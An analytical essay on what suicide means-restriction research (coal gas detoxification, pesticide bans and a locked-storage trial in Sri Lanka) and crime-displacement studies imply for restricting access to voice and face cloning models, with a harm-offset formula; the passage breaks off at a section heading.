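# What means restriction evidence implies for limiting access to voice and face cloning models

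## What means restriction is and how harm can be displaced

Means restriction tries to reduce harm by limiting access to the things people use to cause it, rather than by changing their motives or punishing them afterwards. Governments have tried it with poisons, firearms and acid, and most of the research comes from suicide prevention and criminology. More recently, companies and lawmakers have applied the idea to voice and face cloning, which use software to generate speech, images or video imitating an identifiable person.

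Withholding a cloning tool may reduce harm, or it may only move the harm elsewhere. A fraudster who cannot get one voice cloning service might give up, find another service, or fall back on text messages. Substitution means that a person blocked from one means uses another. Displacement is the wider term, for harm that moves to another means, place, time or target instead of falling. The offset is the share of the prevented harm that returns through substitution, and much of the dispute over means restriction is about how large it is.

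### The coal gas case

The classic case is the removal of toxic gas from British homes. In the 1950s household gas came from coal and contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Over the next two decades suppliers removed the carbon monoxide and switched to natural gas, for reasons unrelated to suicide. Suicide by domestic gas almost disappeared. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, reported that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide kept rising in most other European countries. Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, gives Clarke and Mayhew's counts for 1958 to 1977.

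| Period | Gas suicides | Other suicides | All suicides | Offset if every extra non-gas death was a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 to 1977 | 2,637 to 8 | 2,661 to 3,936 | 5,298 to 3,944 | 48% |
| 1963 to 1975 | about 2,290 to almost none | about 3,430 to 3,690 | 5,714 to 3,693 | about 12% |

The last column is the rise in other suicides divided by the fall in gas suicides. This makes the harsh assumption that every additional person who died by another method would otherwise have used gas, yet total deaths still fell by a quarter or more. The gap between 48% and 12% comes mostly from the choice of starting year. Non-gas suicides rose by roughly 770 between 1958 and 1963, while gas suicides fell by about 350. Unless gas suicides would otherwise have climbed, at least half of that early rise must have had another cause.

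Later writers are often less cautious about displacement than early researchers were. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, for instance, describes a 30% decline in national suicide rates without compensatory increases in other methods. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicide fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell, but that suicide by other methods had generally increased, markedly so in some groups.

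*Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) analysed suicides from 1950 to 1975 by method, age and sex. Among women and younger men, a rise in fatal drug overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly and suicides by all other methods fell, even though doctors prescribed barbiturates and tricyclic antidepressants, both dangerous in overdose, more often to older men than to younger ones. For people to switch methods, the alternative evidently had to be acceptable to them as well as available.

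The economy may explain some of the rise in suicide by other methods. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, noted that unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971 while suicide fell, contrary to earlier British experience. But suicide by means other than gas correlated with unemployment at +0.88 between 1955 and 1980. This is weak evidence, because any two series that both trend upward will correlate, but it offers a possible explanation for the extra deaths that doesn't involve people switching from gas to other methods.

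Gas suicide nearly vanished in the Netherlands between 1962 and 1973, yet the total suicide rate rose by 31%, according to *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021). In a follow-up paper, *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew argued that other forms of suicide happened to be rising at the same time and masked the benefit, but Lester reanalyzed the Dutch data and found evidence of displacement. The rates that Lim and colleagues compiled allow a rough check. Gas suicide fell by 13.6 per million people, while suicide by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched methods, that would account for less than half of the rise. So something else was also pushing Dutch suicide up, as Clarke and Mayhew held, but some people may still have switched.

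Lim and colleagues also compared 29 restrictions on various poisons across countries. If switching were complete, other suicides would rise by as much as deaths from the restricted poison fell, giving a slope of −1. They estimated a slope of −0.06, not distinguishable from zero. But after gas detoxification, suicide by other methods rose in eight countries, including England and Wales. Lim and colleagues attributed this to background trends such as the spread of cars and of toxic psychiatric medicines. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of 20 systematic reviews, concluded that the gas evidence did include some substitution. The most defensible reading of the British case is that some people switched methods, especially women and younger men, and that their deaths offset at most about half of the gain and probably much less.

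*Suicide epidemics* examined the reverse case, in which a new method becomes available. It studied three periods when a new method of gassing spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan, and found that overall suicide rates generally rose. If the total were fixed and people simply used whatever was available, the rates would not have changed. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* gives the usual explanation for why restriction can prevent deaths: suicidal crises are short, many people have a preferred method, and a delay can last until the period of highest risk has passed. People who do switch may also choose a less lethal method and survive.

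### The ways harm can move

Criminologists have the fullest vocabulary for displacement. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for police, distinguishes five forms, and CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* gives examples of most of them.

- **Means** (criminologists say "tactical"): offenders commit the same crime by another method. Pirates changed their tactics after ships and ports stepped up their guard.
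- **Place:** offenders move to another location, often one close to a police patrol's route.
- **Time:** offenders wait until a patrol that they believe to be temporary has gone.
- **Target:** offenders choose different victims. After one scheme to mark household property, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose.
- **Offense:** offenders take up a different crime. After one project fitted homes with security devices, vehicle theft and robbery increased.

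Substitution, as defined above, corresponds to displacement by means. Suicide research gives a clear example of displacement by place. Steeg and colleagues cite an analysis in which barriers cut suicides by 86% at the protected sites, while suicides at nearby sites rose by 44%. Lim and colleagues report the net result, a 28% fall in all suicides by jumping. A separate pooled analysis found no significant increase at other sites, but its central estimate was a 46% rise, close to the 44% in the first analysis, with a wide margin of error.

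Guerette calls displacement benign when the new crime is less serious, less frequent or falls on less vulnerable people, and malign when it makes matters worse. The public is better off, for example, if a robber switches to petty theft. The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in places or at times that the measure did not cover.

### How often crime is displaced

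Clarke and Mayhew argued from the coal gas case that if removing an opportunity can prevent suicide, which most people attribute to strong inner motives, it should also prevent ordinary crime, since most crime has shallower motives. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and identity checks to make a particular crime harder or riskier. Many evaluators had checked for several forms of displacement in one project, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results of 572 such checks.

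| Form | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion of benefits observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Means | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All forms | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These percentages measure how often displacement appeared, not how large it was. For 13 of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could also measure how much crime moved elsewhere, and on average it was less than the amount prevented. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places and concluded that these measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which covered 43 studies of larger areas, found that displacement was uncommon there too.

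CREST's figure looks much higher, with 38 of 69 studies (55%) finding some displacement. This is partly because CREST counts differently from Guerette and Bowers. If a study checks for four forms of displacement and finds one, CREST counts one positive study, while Guerette and Bowers count one positive check out of four.

The more serious problem for cloning tools is that only 49 of the checks in the table concern displacement by means, the form that matters most when someone withdraws software. Almost half concern place. The reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends treating the percentages as a general guide. The Center also warns that some displacement, such as offenders turning to internet fraud, leaves no trace in the data. The 22% figure for displacement by means is therefore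 a poor basis for predicting what a blocked user of a cloning tool will do.

The center's account of who switches is more useful. Career criminals, people with addictions and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another way, while people who act on emotion or merely take an easy opportunity are more likely to stop. Offenders also prefer places, targets and techniques they already know, so having to learn new skills deters many of them, at least for a while. Even those who offend for money do not always switch. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced check fraud, with no sign that offenders shifted to other plausible crimes.

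This account weakens Clarke and Mayhew's inference from suicide to crime. How long a motive lasts may matter more for substitution than how strong it is. A suicidal crisis is intense but usually brief, while a fraudster's wish for money is less intense but lasts longer.

### A formula for the harm prevented

Counting the people who switch is only half of the calculation, because a switched use may do much less harm than the original, or just as much. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

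**Net harm prevented = B × r × (1 − s × h)**

B is the harm people do with a means before it is restricted. The restriction blocks a share r of uses, a share s of the blocked users switch to something else, and a switched use does h times as much harm as the original. The harm first falls by B × r. Switching then brings back a fraction s × h of the harm removed, which is the offset.

Suppose B is 100 units of harm, the restriction blocks 80% of uses (r = 0.8), and 90% of the blocked users switch to a replacement (s = 0.9). The restriction first removes 80 units, but the users who switch were responsible for 72 of them. If the replacement is a fifth as harmful as the original (h = 0.2), these users cause 14.4 units of new harm, and the restriction prevents 65.6 units overall. If the replacement is nearly as harmful (h = 0.95), they cause 68.4 units, and the restriction prevents only 11.6.

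Restriction can therefore work even when nearly everyone switches, provided the substitute is much less harmful. It would prevent 65.6 units of harm if 90% of blocked users switched to a weak substitute, but only 40 if half switched to something equally harmful. If the replacement is more harmful than the original, h exceeds 1. Once s × h also exceeds 1, the restriction increases total harm, which is malign displacement.

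In suicide research, h depends largely on case fatality, the share of people using a given method who die from it. Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, contrast pesticides that killed more than 20% of those who took them with the methods available for impulsive self-harm in countries such as Britain, which often kill fewer than 1%. Switching from a method that kills 20% to one that kills 1% gives an h of about 0.05, which helps explain why pesticide bans could cut deaths sharply. The coal gas figures give only the product of s and h, because death counts leave out people who switched methods and survived.

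The value of r depends on how completely the restriction reaches the means already in use. New gas came through the same pipes to every home, so r for British domestic gas was close to 1. Catalytic converters, which remove most of the carbon monoxide from car exhaust, reached only new cars, and the older ones stayed on the road. Lim and colleagues report that the rate of suicide by car exhaust in Australia was 36% higher about ten years after converters arrived than just before.

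The formula assumes that blocked uses are as harmful as the average use, so it will overstate the benefit if the most dangerous users are also the best at getting around a block. It also leaves out diffusion of benefits and any loss to legitimate users.

### Cloning tools and the three access regimes

A voice cloning model learns from recordings of many speakers how voices differ. Given a sample of one person's speech, it can read any text aloud in a voice close to that person's. Face cloning tools place a person's face in an existing photograph or video, or generate a new photograph or video of that person. People use these technologies for dubbing, film production and restoring speech to patients who have lost it.

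Three kinds of harm dominate the debate. In impersonation fraud, a caller uses the cloned voice of a relative or company executive to ask for money. A sexual deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person made without their consent. Political fakes make a candidate or official appear to say or do something they didn't. The substitutes for cloning differ across these harms, so h will differ too. A fraudster without a cloned voice can still send a text message, but someone who wants a realistic sexual image of a classmate has fewer alternatives to cloning models.

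Developers release cloning models under three main access regimes, and each gives them a different point at which to restrict.

**Gated access** means that the provider gives a model or feature only to users it has vetted. It might ask them to verify their identity, name their employer and state their purpose.

**API controls** apply to each use. The model stays on the provider's servers, and customers send it requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The provider can require evidence that a speaker consented, refuse requests to imitate well-known politicians, and keep logs that help trace abuse. A provider can combine the two regimes by vetting its customers and then checking what they do.

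**Open weights** are model files that anyone can download, copy and run without the developer. The developer can attach a license or build in a filter, but a user with the files can ignore the license and often remove the filter. Other people can also extend the model, for example with an adapter, a small add-on file that makes an open image model reproduce a particular person or style. A developer can restrict access by not publishing the model, or a hosting site can take it down. Taking it down stops new downloads from that site, but existing copies still work, much as emissions rules for new cars left the exhaust of older cars unchanged.

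The effect of a takedown or a refusal to publish also depends on the model's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools allow. If an equally good model is easy to find online, s and h are both likely to be high, and the restriction will prevent little harm even if it blocks every use of the model it targets.

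## Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka and other countries

Pesticide bans test how much the effect of a restriction depends on the substitutes that remain, because governments that banned the most toxic products usually left many others on sale. *Prevention of suicide with regulations aimed at restricting access* (Gunnell, Knipe and colleagues, 2017) estimates that 14% to 20% of suicides worldwide involve pesticides. Families in the farming areas of Asia often keep these products at home. *Banning highly hazardous pesticides saves the lives of young people* notes that many of those who die had not intended to die and had planned little. Our World in Data's *Bans on highly toxic pesticides could be an effective way* (2025) cites interviews with Sri Lankan survivors of self-poisoning, 85% of whom chose their method because it was within reach.

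### The Sri Lankan bans

Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world in the mid-1990s, and about 80% of those deaths involved pesticides. *From pesticides to medicinal drugs* (De Silva, Senanayake and colleagues, 2012) reports that the rate peaked at 47 suicides per 100,000 people in 1995. By then the government had already begun to withdraw pesticides in stages. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades pesticides by how poisonous they are in a single exposure, and Class I is the most toxic.

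| Years | Products banned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 and 1976 | DDT, endrin and three others | Little change in suicide |
| 1984 | Parathion and methyl parathion | The long rise in suicide levelled off |
| 1995 | The remaining Class I products | The first sustained fall |
| 1998 | Endosulfan, an insecticide | A further fall |
| 2008 to 2011 | Dimethoate and fenthion (insecticides) and paraquat (a weedkiller) | Pesticide suicides halved between 2011 and 2015 |
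| 2013 to 2016 | Chlorpyrifos, glyphosate and others, for reasons unrelated to acute toxicity | Deaths per hospital admission rose slightly |

The first row shows that bans can achieve little. In their 2014 study of police records, Knipe and colleagues suggest two reasons why the bans of the 1970s had so little effect. Few people may have used those products for suicide, or other toxic products may have replaced them quickly, especially after Sri Lanka opened its economy in 1977 and more pesticides came onto the market.

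The later bans coincided with a fall in suicides by self-poisoning, mostly with pesticides, from 42 per 100,000 in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. Suicides by hanging rose from 3 per 100,000 in 1975–77 to 8 in 2010–12. Even if all the additional people who died by hanging would otherwise have taken poison, this increase would offset only about a sixth of the fall in self-poisoning suicides.

### How far other suicides rose

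Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, studied the 2008–2011 bans more closely. They took police counts of suicides by method, age and sex, fitted a trend to the counts from 2001 to 2010, and extended it to 2015. They estimated the bans' effect as the difference between the extended trend and the actual counts. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals.

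| Suicides | Rate per 100,000 in 2011 | Rate per 100,000 in 2015 | Deaths in 2015 compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 8.5 | 4.2 | 937 fewer (574 to 1,389) |
| By other methods | 9.9 | 10.1 | 394 more (188 to 578) |
| All | 18.3 | 14.3 | 495 fewer (191 to 828) |

Knipe and colleagues describe the rise in suicides by other methods as relatively modest. Without adjusting for the earlier trend, the rate rose 2%, offsetting about 5% of the fall in pesticide suicides. The increase is much larger when measured against that trend. Suicides by other methods had been declining before 2011, and by 2015 they were 23% higher than if the decline had continued. That excess of 394 deaths equals 42% of the pesticide deaths avoided.

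The larger figure probably overstates switching, since it assumes that nothing else could have ended the earlier decline. But a reader who sees only the 2% will think that substitution was negligible, which this study doesn't establish. As with British gas, the size of the offset depends heavily on the baseline.

The conclusion that total suicides fell is more robust. In 2015 they were 14% below the trend. The gap was 26% when the researchers counted the ban period from 2008 instead of 2011, and 13% when they counted it from 2012. All of these estimates extend an old trend several years ahead, and the researchers warn that figures from a single country cannot prove that the bans caused the fall.

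### Attempts and deaths per attempt

Deaths from poisoning equal the number of people who take poison multiplied by the case fatality, the share of them who die. A ban could lower either. Hospital records help distinguish the two effects, but they miss people who die before reaching a hospital and sometimes count transferred patients twice.

*Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka* (Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025) examined national hospital records from 2004 to 2019. Admissions for pesticide poisoning rose by 36% between 2004 and 2012, but the share of these patients who died fell by half between 2008 and 2012. Knipe and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern. Between 2004 and 2010, admissions for all kinds of poisoning rose by 41% among men and 56% among women, while the share of pesticide poisoning patients who died roughly halved in both groups.

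So until 2012 people evidently kept taking pesticides despite the bans, but they took different ones. Before the bans, the three products that the government withdrew in 2008–2011 had killed between about 15% and 43% of the hospital patients who took them, while several of the products still on sale killed fewer than 10%. In the previous section's formula, s was high but h was low. Most survivors did not later die by suicide, either. Fewer than 5% of people who harm themselves do, according to *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies from several countries.

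After 2012, hospital admissions for pesticide poisoning fell by 58.5% in five years, while case fatality stopped falling. The usual explanation, that people attempt suicide as often but with less toxic pesticides, therefore fits the first years of the bans better than the later ones. The halving of pesticide suicides reported in the 2017 study ran from 2011 to 2015, so most of it belongs to the later period.

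Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues do not know why admissions fell. They suggest that the replacement products may have cost more, so that fewer households kept them. People may also have switched to hanging, which the hospital records do not capture. If they did, some of the fall in admissions reflects substitution rather than a benefit. Switching to medicines is a less likely explanation, because admissions for medicine poisoning also fell after 2012.

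Later police figures make it harder to dismiss the possibility that some people switched from pesticides to hanging. *Reflections on the trends of suicide in Sri Lanka 1997–2022* reports that total suicides declined until about 2015, but that suicide among men has risen since 2016, mostly by hanging. The Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2025) cites WHO figures showing that hanging accounted for 69.9% of suicides in 2022 and pesticides for 14.0%. At a total rate of 15 suicides per 100,000 people, that is about 10 deaths per 100,000 by hanging and 2 by pesticide.

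However, the rise among men began about five years after the main bans, later than would be expected if people had simply switched to the next available method. Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues note that newspapers in 2014 and 2015 mentioned hanging more often than any other method, and that this coverage may have encouraged its use. Substitution may also be slow if a method has to become familiar before many people consider it. Even so, the total suicide rate in 2022 was about a third of its 1995 peak.

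### When a ban leaves something worse on sale

People also switched between pesticides. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* (Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues, 2020) used hospital, police, coroner and court records to trace 337 suicides in one farming district between 2011 and 2016. Pesticides caused 193 of these deaths, and the researchers identified the product in 105. Two insecticides that were still legal accounted for 56% of the identified cases. The same two accounted for only 7% of pesticide suicides in an earlier hospital study covering 2002 to 2008.

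Weerasinghe and colleagues found no deaths from dimethoate or fenthion. Other banned products still caused some deaths, probably because households had kept old containers or shops were selling off their stock. Farmers use up their pesticides, so a ban on new sales eventually removes the products from farms too. The researchers cite earlier work in which banned products were no longer used in suicides within a few years.

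The government banned chlorpyrifos in 2014 over other health concerns, although it was less deadly than some of the insecticides that remained. Farmers and people in crisis turned to more dangerous replacements. The case fatality of pesticide poisoning gradually rose again to another peak in 2018, which was still 60% below the 2005 peak. Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that suicides would have fallen faster if chlorpyrifos had stayed on the market.

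This is malign displacement within a policy that worked overall. A regulator who removes a means has to know what people will use next and keep checking. The same applies to cloning tools, since withdrawing one that has stronger safeguards than its rivals may send its users to those rivals.

### Evidence from other countries

The review by Lim and colleagues found 23 studies of pesticide restrictions in 15 countries. Pesticide suicides fell in 19 of them. For seven restrictions, the reviewers could compare the rate a year before with the rate about five years after. The rate fell by 31% to 63% in six of these. The seventh was in Crete, where there were too few deaths to give a clear answer.

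The review by Gunnell and colleagues covered 27 studies in 16 countries, and pesticide suicides fell in most of those countries. Only five of the studies accounted for existing trends. Four of those five found that both pesticide suicides and total suicides fell, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

Rubbo, Tu and colleagues reviewed nine studies published since 2017, from six Asian countries by their count. All nine found a fall in pesticide suicides, ranging from 28% to 60.5% in the six studies that accounted for earlier trends. Four of the five studies that also measured total suicides reported a decline. Only one of the nine had a low risk of bias on every criterion.

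In December 2025, Steeg and colleagues graded the 20 reviews they covered and rated 12 "critically low", including five of the nine that covered pesticides. The most common faults were failing to register a plan in advance and failing to list the excluded studies. These faults make it harder to tell whether reviewers chose their studies fairly, but they do not show that the studies were wrong. The three reviews described here received grades from moderate to high. However, 15 of the studies in Gunnell and colleagues' review also appear in Lim and colleagues', so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviews were independent.

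Total suicides changed differently in three countries after pesticide suicides fell. The table gives rates per 100,000 from Lim and colleagues, except for the Bangladeshi totals, which are derived from the pesticide shares that Rubbo, Tu and colleagues report.

| Country and ban | Period | Pesticide suicides | Other suicides | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: paraquat, 2011–2012 | 2011 to 2013 | 5.3 to 2.7 | 29.6 to 27.6 | 34.9 to 30.3 |
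| Bangladesh: Class I products, 2000 | 1996 to 2014 | 6.3 to 2.2 | 7.8 to 8.3 | 14.1 to 10.5 |
| Taiwan: 36 formulations, 1980s and 1990s | 1987 to 2010 | 7.7 to 2.5 | 11.1 to 18.8 | 18.8 to 21.3 |

In South Korea, suicides by other methods fell too, so there is no sign that many people switched to them. But the fall in pesticide suicides accounts for only a little over half of the total drop, so something besides the paraquat ban was lowering suicide in those years.

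Bangladesh looks more like Sri Lanka. Pesticide suicides fell by 65%, and a small rise in other deaths offset about an eighth of that decline. The total is less certain than it appears in the table, because Lim and colleagues describe the original measure as "unnatural deaths" rather than suicides.

Taiwan is the hardest case for means restriction. Pesticide suicides fell by 5.2 per 100,000 while suicides by other methods rose by 7.7, so people switching methods could in principle account for the entire fall, though not for the entire rise. The timing counts against this explanation. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* (Lin and Lu, 2011) found no general move to other methods from 1983 to 1993, the first decade of restrictions. Total suicides began to climb only after 1993, as unemployment was rising.

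Taiwan's early bans also left paraquat on sale. The government phased it out between 2018 and 2020, and in 2020 pesticide suicides were 44% lower than expected and total suicides were 7% lower. Pesticides had accounted for about 12% of suicides, so a 44% cut could lower the total by only about 5%. The rest of the decline must have had another cause or been due to chance.

### Hanging in India

India banned endosulfan nationally in 2011. By 2014, according to Our World in Data, pesticide suicides were 48% lower than they would have been without a ban, but total suicides were only 10% lower. The article attributes the gap to a rise in hanging. The two percentages alone don't establish this, because one is relative to pesticide suicides and the other to all suicides. If a fifth of all suicides were by pesticide, halving pesticide suicides would cut the total by a tenth even if nobody switched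 to another method.

The evidence of an offset is better in India, where Lim and colleagues report that hanging rose rapidly and total suicides probably stayed level or increased. However, their figures begin in 2001, ten years before the national ban. According to Our World in Data, the offset seems to have been much larger among men, whose total suicide rate barely fell. In the state of Kerala, which banned endosulfan in 2005 and 14 pesticides in 2011, pesticide suicides had fallen by 48% by 2015, while total suicides had risen by 3%. Some men in India probably switched to hanging, but nobody has separated them from those who would have chosen hanging anyway.

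Even a perfect ban can do little to reduce total suicides where pesticides cause few of them. In the studies that Rubbo, Tu and colleagues reviewed, pesticides accounted for 15% to 51% of suicides in poorer countries but only 8% to 12% in richer ones. A ban's effect also depends on enforcement. Nepal's suicide rate has not changed despite its bans, and Our World in Data reports that banned products are still among the leading means there, which suggests that people can still buy them.

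### Better hospitals, a better economy or earlier trends

Better medical care is the most serious alternative explanation for the Sri Lankan results, since it would also lower case fatality. De Silva and colleagues found that deaths per 100 pesticide admissions fell steadily from 11.0 in 1997 to 5.1 in 2008. Most of that fall came before the government had withdrawn paraquat, dimethoate and fenthion. The decline could reflect improving treatment as easily as a gradual change in the pesticides people took.

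But two observations suggest that treatment is not the whole explanation. Case fatality for medicines and other poisons hardly changed between 2004 and 2010, although it was already so low that better care could do little to lower it. The stronger evidence is that case fatality for pesticides rose again after the bans of 2013–2016, presumably because the products had become more dangerous rather than because hospitals had become worse at treating poisoning.

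Economic change explains the fall in pesticide suicides less well. Sri Lankan unemployment fell steadily for years, and Knipe and colleagues argue in the 2017 study that a steady trend cannot produce an abrupt change in suicide. Their argument would be stronger if the change had been more abrupt, but pesticide suicides were 10% below the trend in 2011, 28% in 2012 and 51% in 2015. A phased ban and dwindling stocks would be expected to widen the gap gradually, but a slow social change could look similar. A general fall in pesticide use is a weaker explanation, because use of insecticides and weedkillers reached a low in 2012 and then partly recovered, while pesticide suicides kept falling.

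Earlier trends make the effect of the first bans harder to isolate than that of the later ones. Suicide among Sri Lankans aged 17 to 25 started to fall in the early 1980s, before the 1984 ban could have had much effect. Knipe and colleagues (2014) offer several possible reasons. A 1980 pesticide control law may have led to informal changes in how people sold and stored these products. Many young women also moved abroad or to cities for work, which took them away from farm chemicals and, if they went abroad, out of the police statistics. Weerasinghe and colleagues cite an estimate that Sri Lanka has saved 93,000 lives since 1995, mostly through regulation. A safer reading is that this number measures the whole decline, and that the bans caused a large but uncertain part of it.

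The best evidence against all three rival explanations comes from comparing rural and urban areas. In the less urban parts of China, pesticide suicides had been rising, and the trend reversed after bans in 2008 and 2016. In the more urban parts, they were already falling, and the bans made no visible difference. South Korea's paraquat ban likewise brought a marked drop in rural areas but did not change the trend in cities. A better economy or better hospitals could explain this only if the improvement reached the countryside but not the cities at about the time of each ban. The contrast is much easier to explain if the bans worked where people had pesticides at home.

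### Why bans did better than licences

Some governments restricted sales of a dangerous pesticide to people with an occupational license instead of banning it. Licensing is the pesticide policy most similar to gated access, so how it compares with bans is important for cloning tools. Lim and colleagues concluded that pesticide suicides fell more often after bans than after licensing, and Steeg and colleagues repeat that conclusion.

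The evidence on licensing buyers rests on very few cases. Britain began to require a license for concentrated paraquat in 1972, yet paraquat suicides rose from 5–10 in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland introduced a similar rule in 1975, and its count rose from 7 in 1974 to 13 in 1976. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. Finland licensed buyers of parathion from 1960, and the rate of parathion suicide fell to 37% of its earlier level. That is the largest fall among the seven restrictions that Lim and colleagues could measure, including all the bans.

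So licensing can work, but its record is less consistent. One likely reason is that licensing screens the buyer, but someone else in the household may take the poison the buyer brings home. Researchers have tested locked storage and shop screening as ways to reduce that risk without a ban. For software, the corresponding risk is that a vetted customer shares an account or leaks the model.

### What the bans cost farmers

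A ban also takes the product away from the many farmers who use it properly. If harvests fell, the loss of food and income could itself cause distress, and perhaps suicides. Our World in Data compared Sri Lanka's rice yields with the dates of its bans and found that yields rose gradually throughout, with no sudden drop after any ban on a specific toxic product. Bangladesh's bans also had no clear effect on harvests. Bonvoisin, Utyasheva and colleagues (2020) likewise write in *Suicide by pesticide poisoning in India* that bans in several South Asian countries reduced suicide without affecting agricultural output.

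In 2021 Sri Lanka's government stopped all imports of fertilizer and pesticide at once, partly to save foreign currency. Rice yields collapsed the following season, some farmers lost more than half of their crop, and the government reversed the policy after seven months. Farmers could not replace everything at short notice, whereas they had coped with losing a few products at a time. Because the ban also covered fertilizer, we can't tell from it how much of the loss came from the lack of pesticides. Highly hazardous products are a small proportion of the pesticides used worldwide, and less toxic ones could often replace them.

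However, national yields can stay level while growers of a particular crop lose out, or while all growers pay more for the same protection. Weerasinghe and colleagues found no evidence from Sri Lanka, Bangladesh or South Korea that bans raised farmers' costs. But Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues suspect that the replacements were more expensive, and Our World in Data says that some substitutes cost more or require training. Sri Lanka's official guidance recommends only one insecticide for one pest of melons and cucumbers. That insecticide is one of the two that now cause most of the identified pesticide suicides in the district Weerasinghe and colleagues studied, and they advise finding an alternative before the government bans it.

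## Locked storage and shop screening for pesticides

Farmers would avoid the costs of a ban if pesticides stayed on sale but were kept from people in crisis. Researchers in Sri Lanka have tested two controls meant to do this: locked containers for farming households, and training that helps shopkeepers recognize and refuse customers who may intend self-harm.

### The storage trial

Locked storage looked promising because most people who poison themselves with pesticides get them at home. Mohamed, Manuweera and colleagues (2009), in *Pattern of pesticide storage before pesticide self-poisoning in rural Sri Lanka*, interviewed 669 patients at a district hospital. Of these, 511 (76%) had used pesticide from the house or garden, and only eight of the 511 had taken it from a locked container. The WHO, the pesticide industry and the International Association for Suicide Prevention all promoted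 locked storage, although only small pilot studies supported it.

Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues ran the first large test of locked storage (*Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, 2017). They randomly divided 180 villages, with 53,382 households and about 224,000 people, into two equal groups. In one group, they gave lockable plastic containers to 20,457 households that farmed or had recently used pesticides. After two weeks they checked that families had installed the containers, then left almost all of them alone for three years, apart from posters and reminders at farmers' meetings. This made the test realistic, because a national program could not keep visiting every home.

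Staff who did not know which villages had containers then counted cases from hospital, police and coroners' records. The table covers people aged 14 and over. A rate ratio below 1 means the villages with containers had fewer cases per person.

| Outcome over three years | Villages with containers | Other villages | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide self-poisoning | 611 | 641 | 0.93 (0.80 to 1.08) |
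| Deaths from pesticide self-poisoning | 47 | 38 | 1.22 (0.79 to 1.87) |
| Non-fatal self-harm, all methods | 1,135 | 1,153 | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.08) |
| Deaths from self-harm, all methods | 82 | 67 | 1.22 (0.88 to 1.68) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect a one-third fall in poisonings, and the interval makes any fall of more than about 20% unlikely. A smaller fall or a small increase remains possible.

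Pearson and colleagues found no evidence that people switched to other methods. They recorded 36 hangings in the villages with containers and 21 in the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Poisonings barely fell, so the containers can't have turned many people towards hanging. But even a little switching would matter, because 70% of the recorded hangings across both groups were fatal, compared with 7% of the pesticide poisonings. In the formula from the first section, h would be about 10, so if one blocked person in ten switched to hanging, the extra deaths would cancel out the lives saved.

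### Why locking made so little difference

One possible explanation is that families stopped using the containers. In five villages that the researchers checked, 72% of households said they were using them after one year and 76% after two. At the end of the third year, a survey of about a quarter of all households found that 53% of those in villages with containers locked their pesticides away at least sometimes, compared with 5% in the other villages. Pearson and colleagues call storage a "very active form of prevention". A family has to lock the pesticide away after every use, keep the key hidden and replace broken locks for as long as it keeps pesticides.

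But lapsed use probably isn't the whole explanation. In the villages with containers, the poisoning rate was 7% lower in the first year, 5% lower in the second and 12% lower in the third, so the containers did no better when they were new. The 53% figure also understates cooperation, because only 61% of households still had pesticides to store, and nearly nine in ten of those said they locked them away at least sometimes.

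A lock may be a weak barrier within a family. About 60% of the patients Mohamed and colleagues interviewed farmed full-time or part-time, and 48% had bought the pesticide themselves. Many people at risk would have had their own key to the container. Others may have known where a relative kept the key, or found the container open. In hindsight, the finding that only eight patients had used locked storage was weak evidence for locks, since hardly any households had them.

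The containers may also have brought pesticides closer to people. Farmers often leave pesticides in their fields, but families put 95% of the containers near the house. By the end of the study, 61% of households in villages with containers were storing pesticides, compared with 52% in villages without them. Pearson and colleagues saw no sign that this raised the risk, though it may have cancelled some of the benefit.

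### Training shopkeepers to refuse a sale

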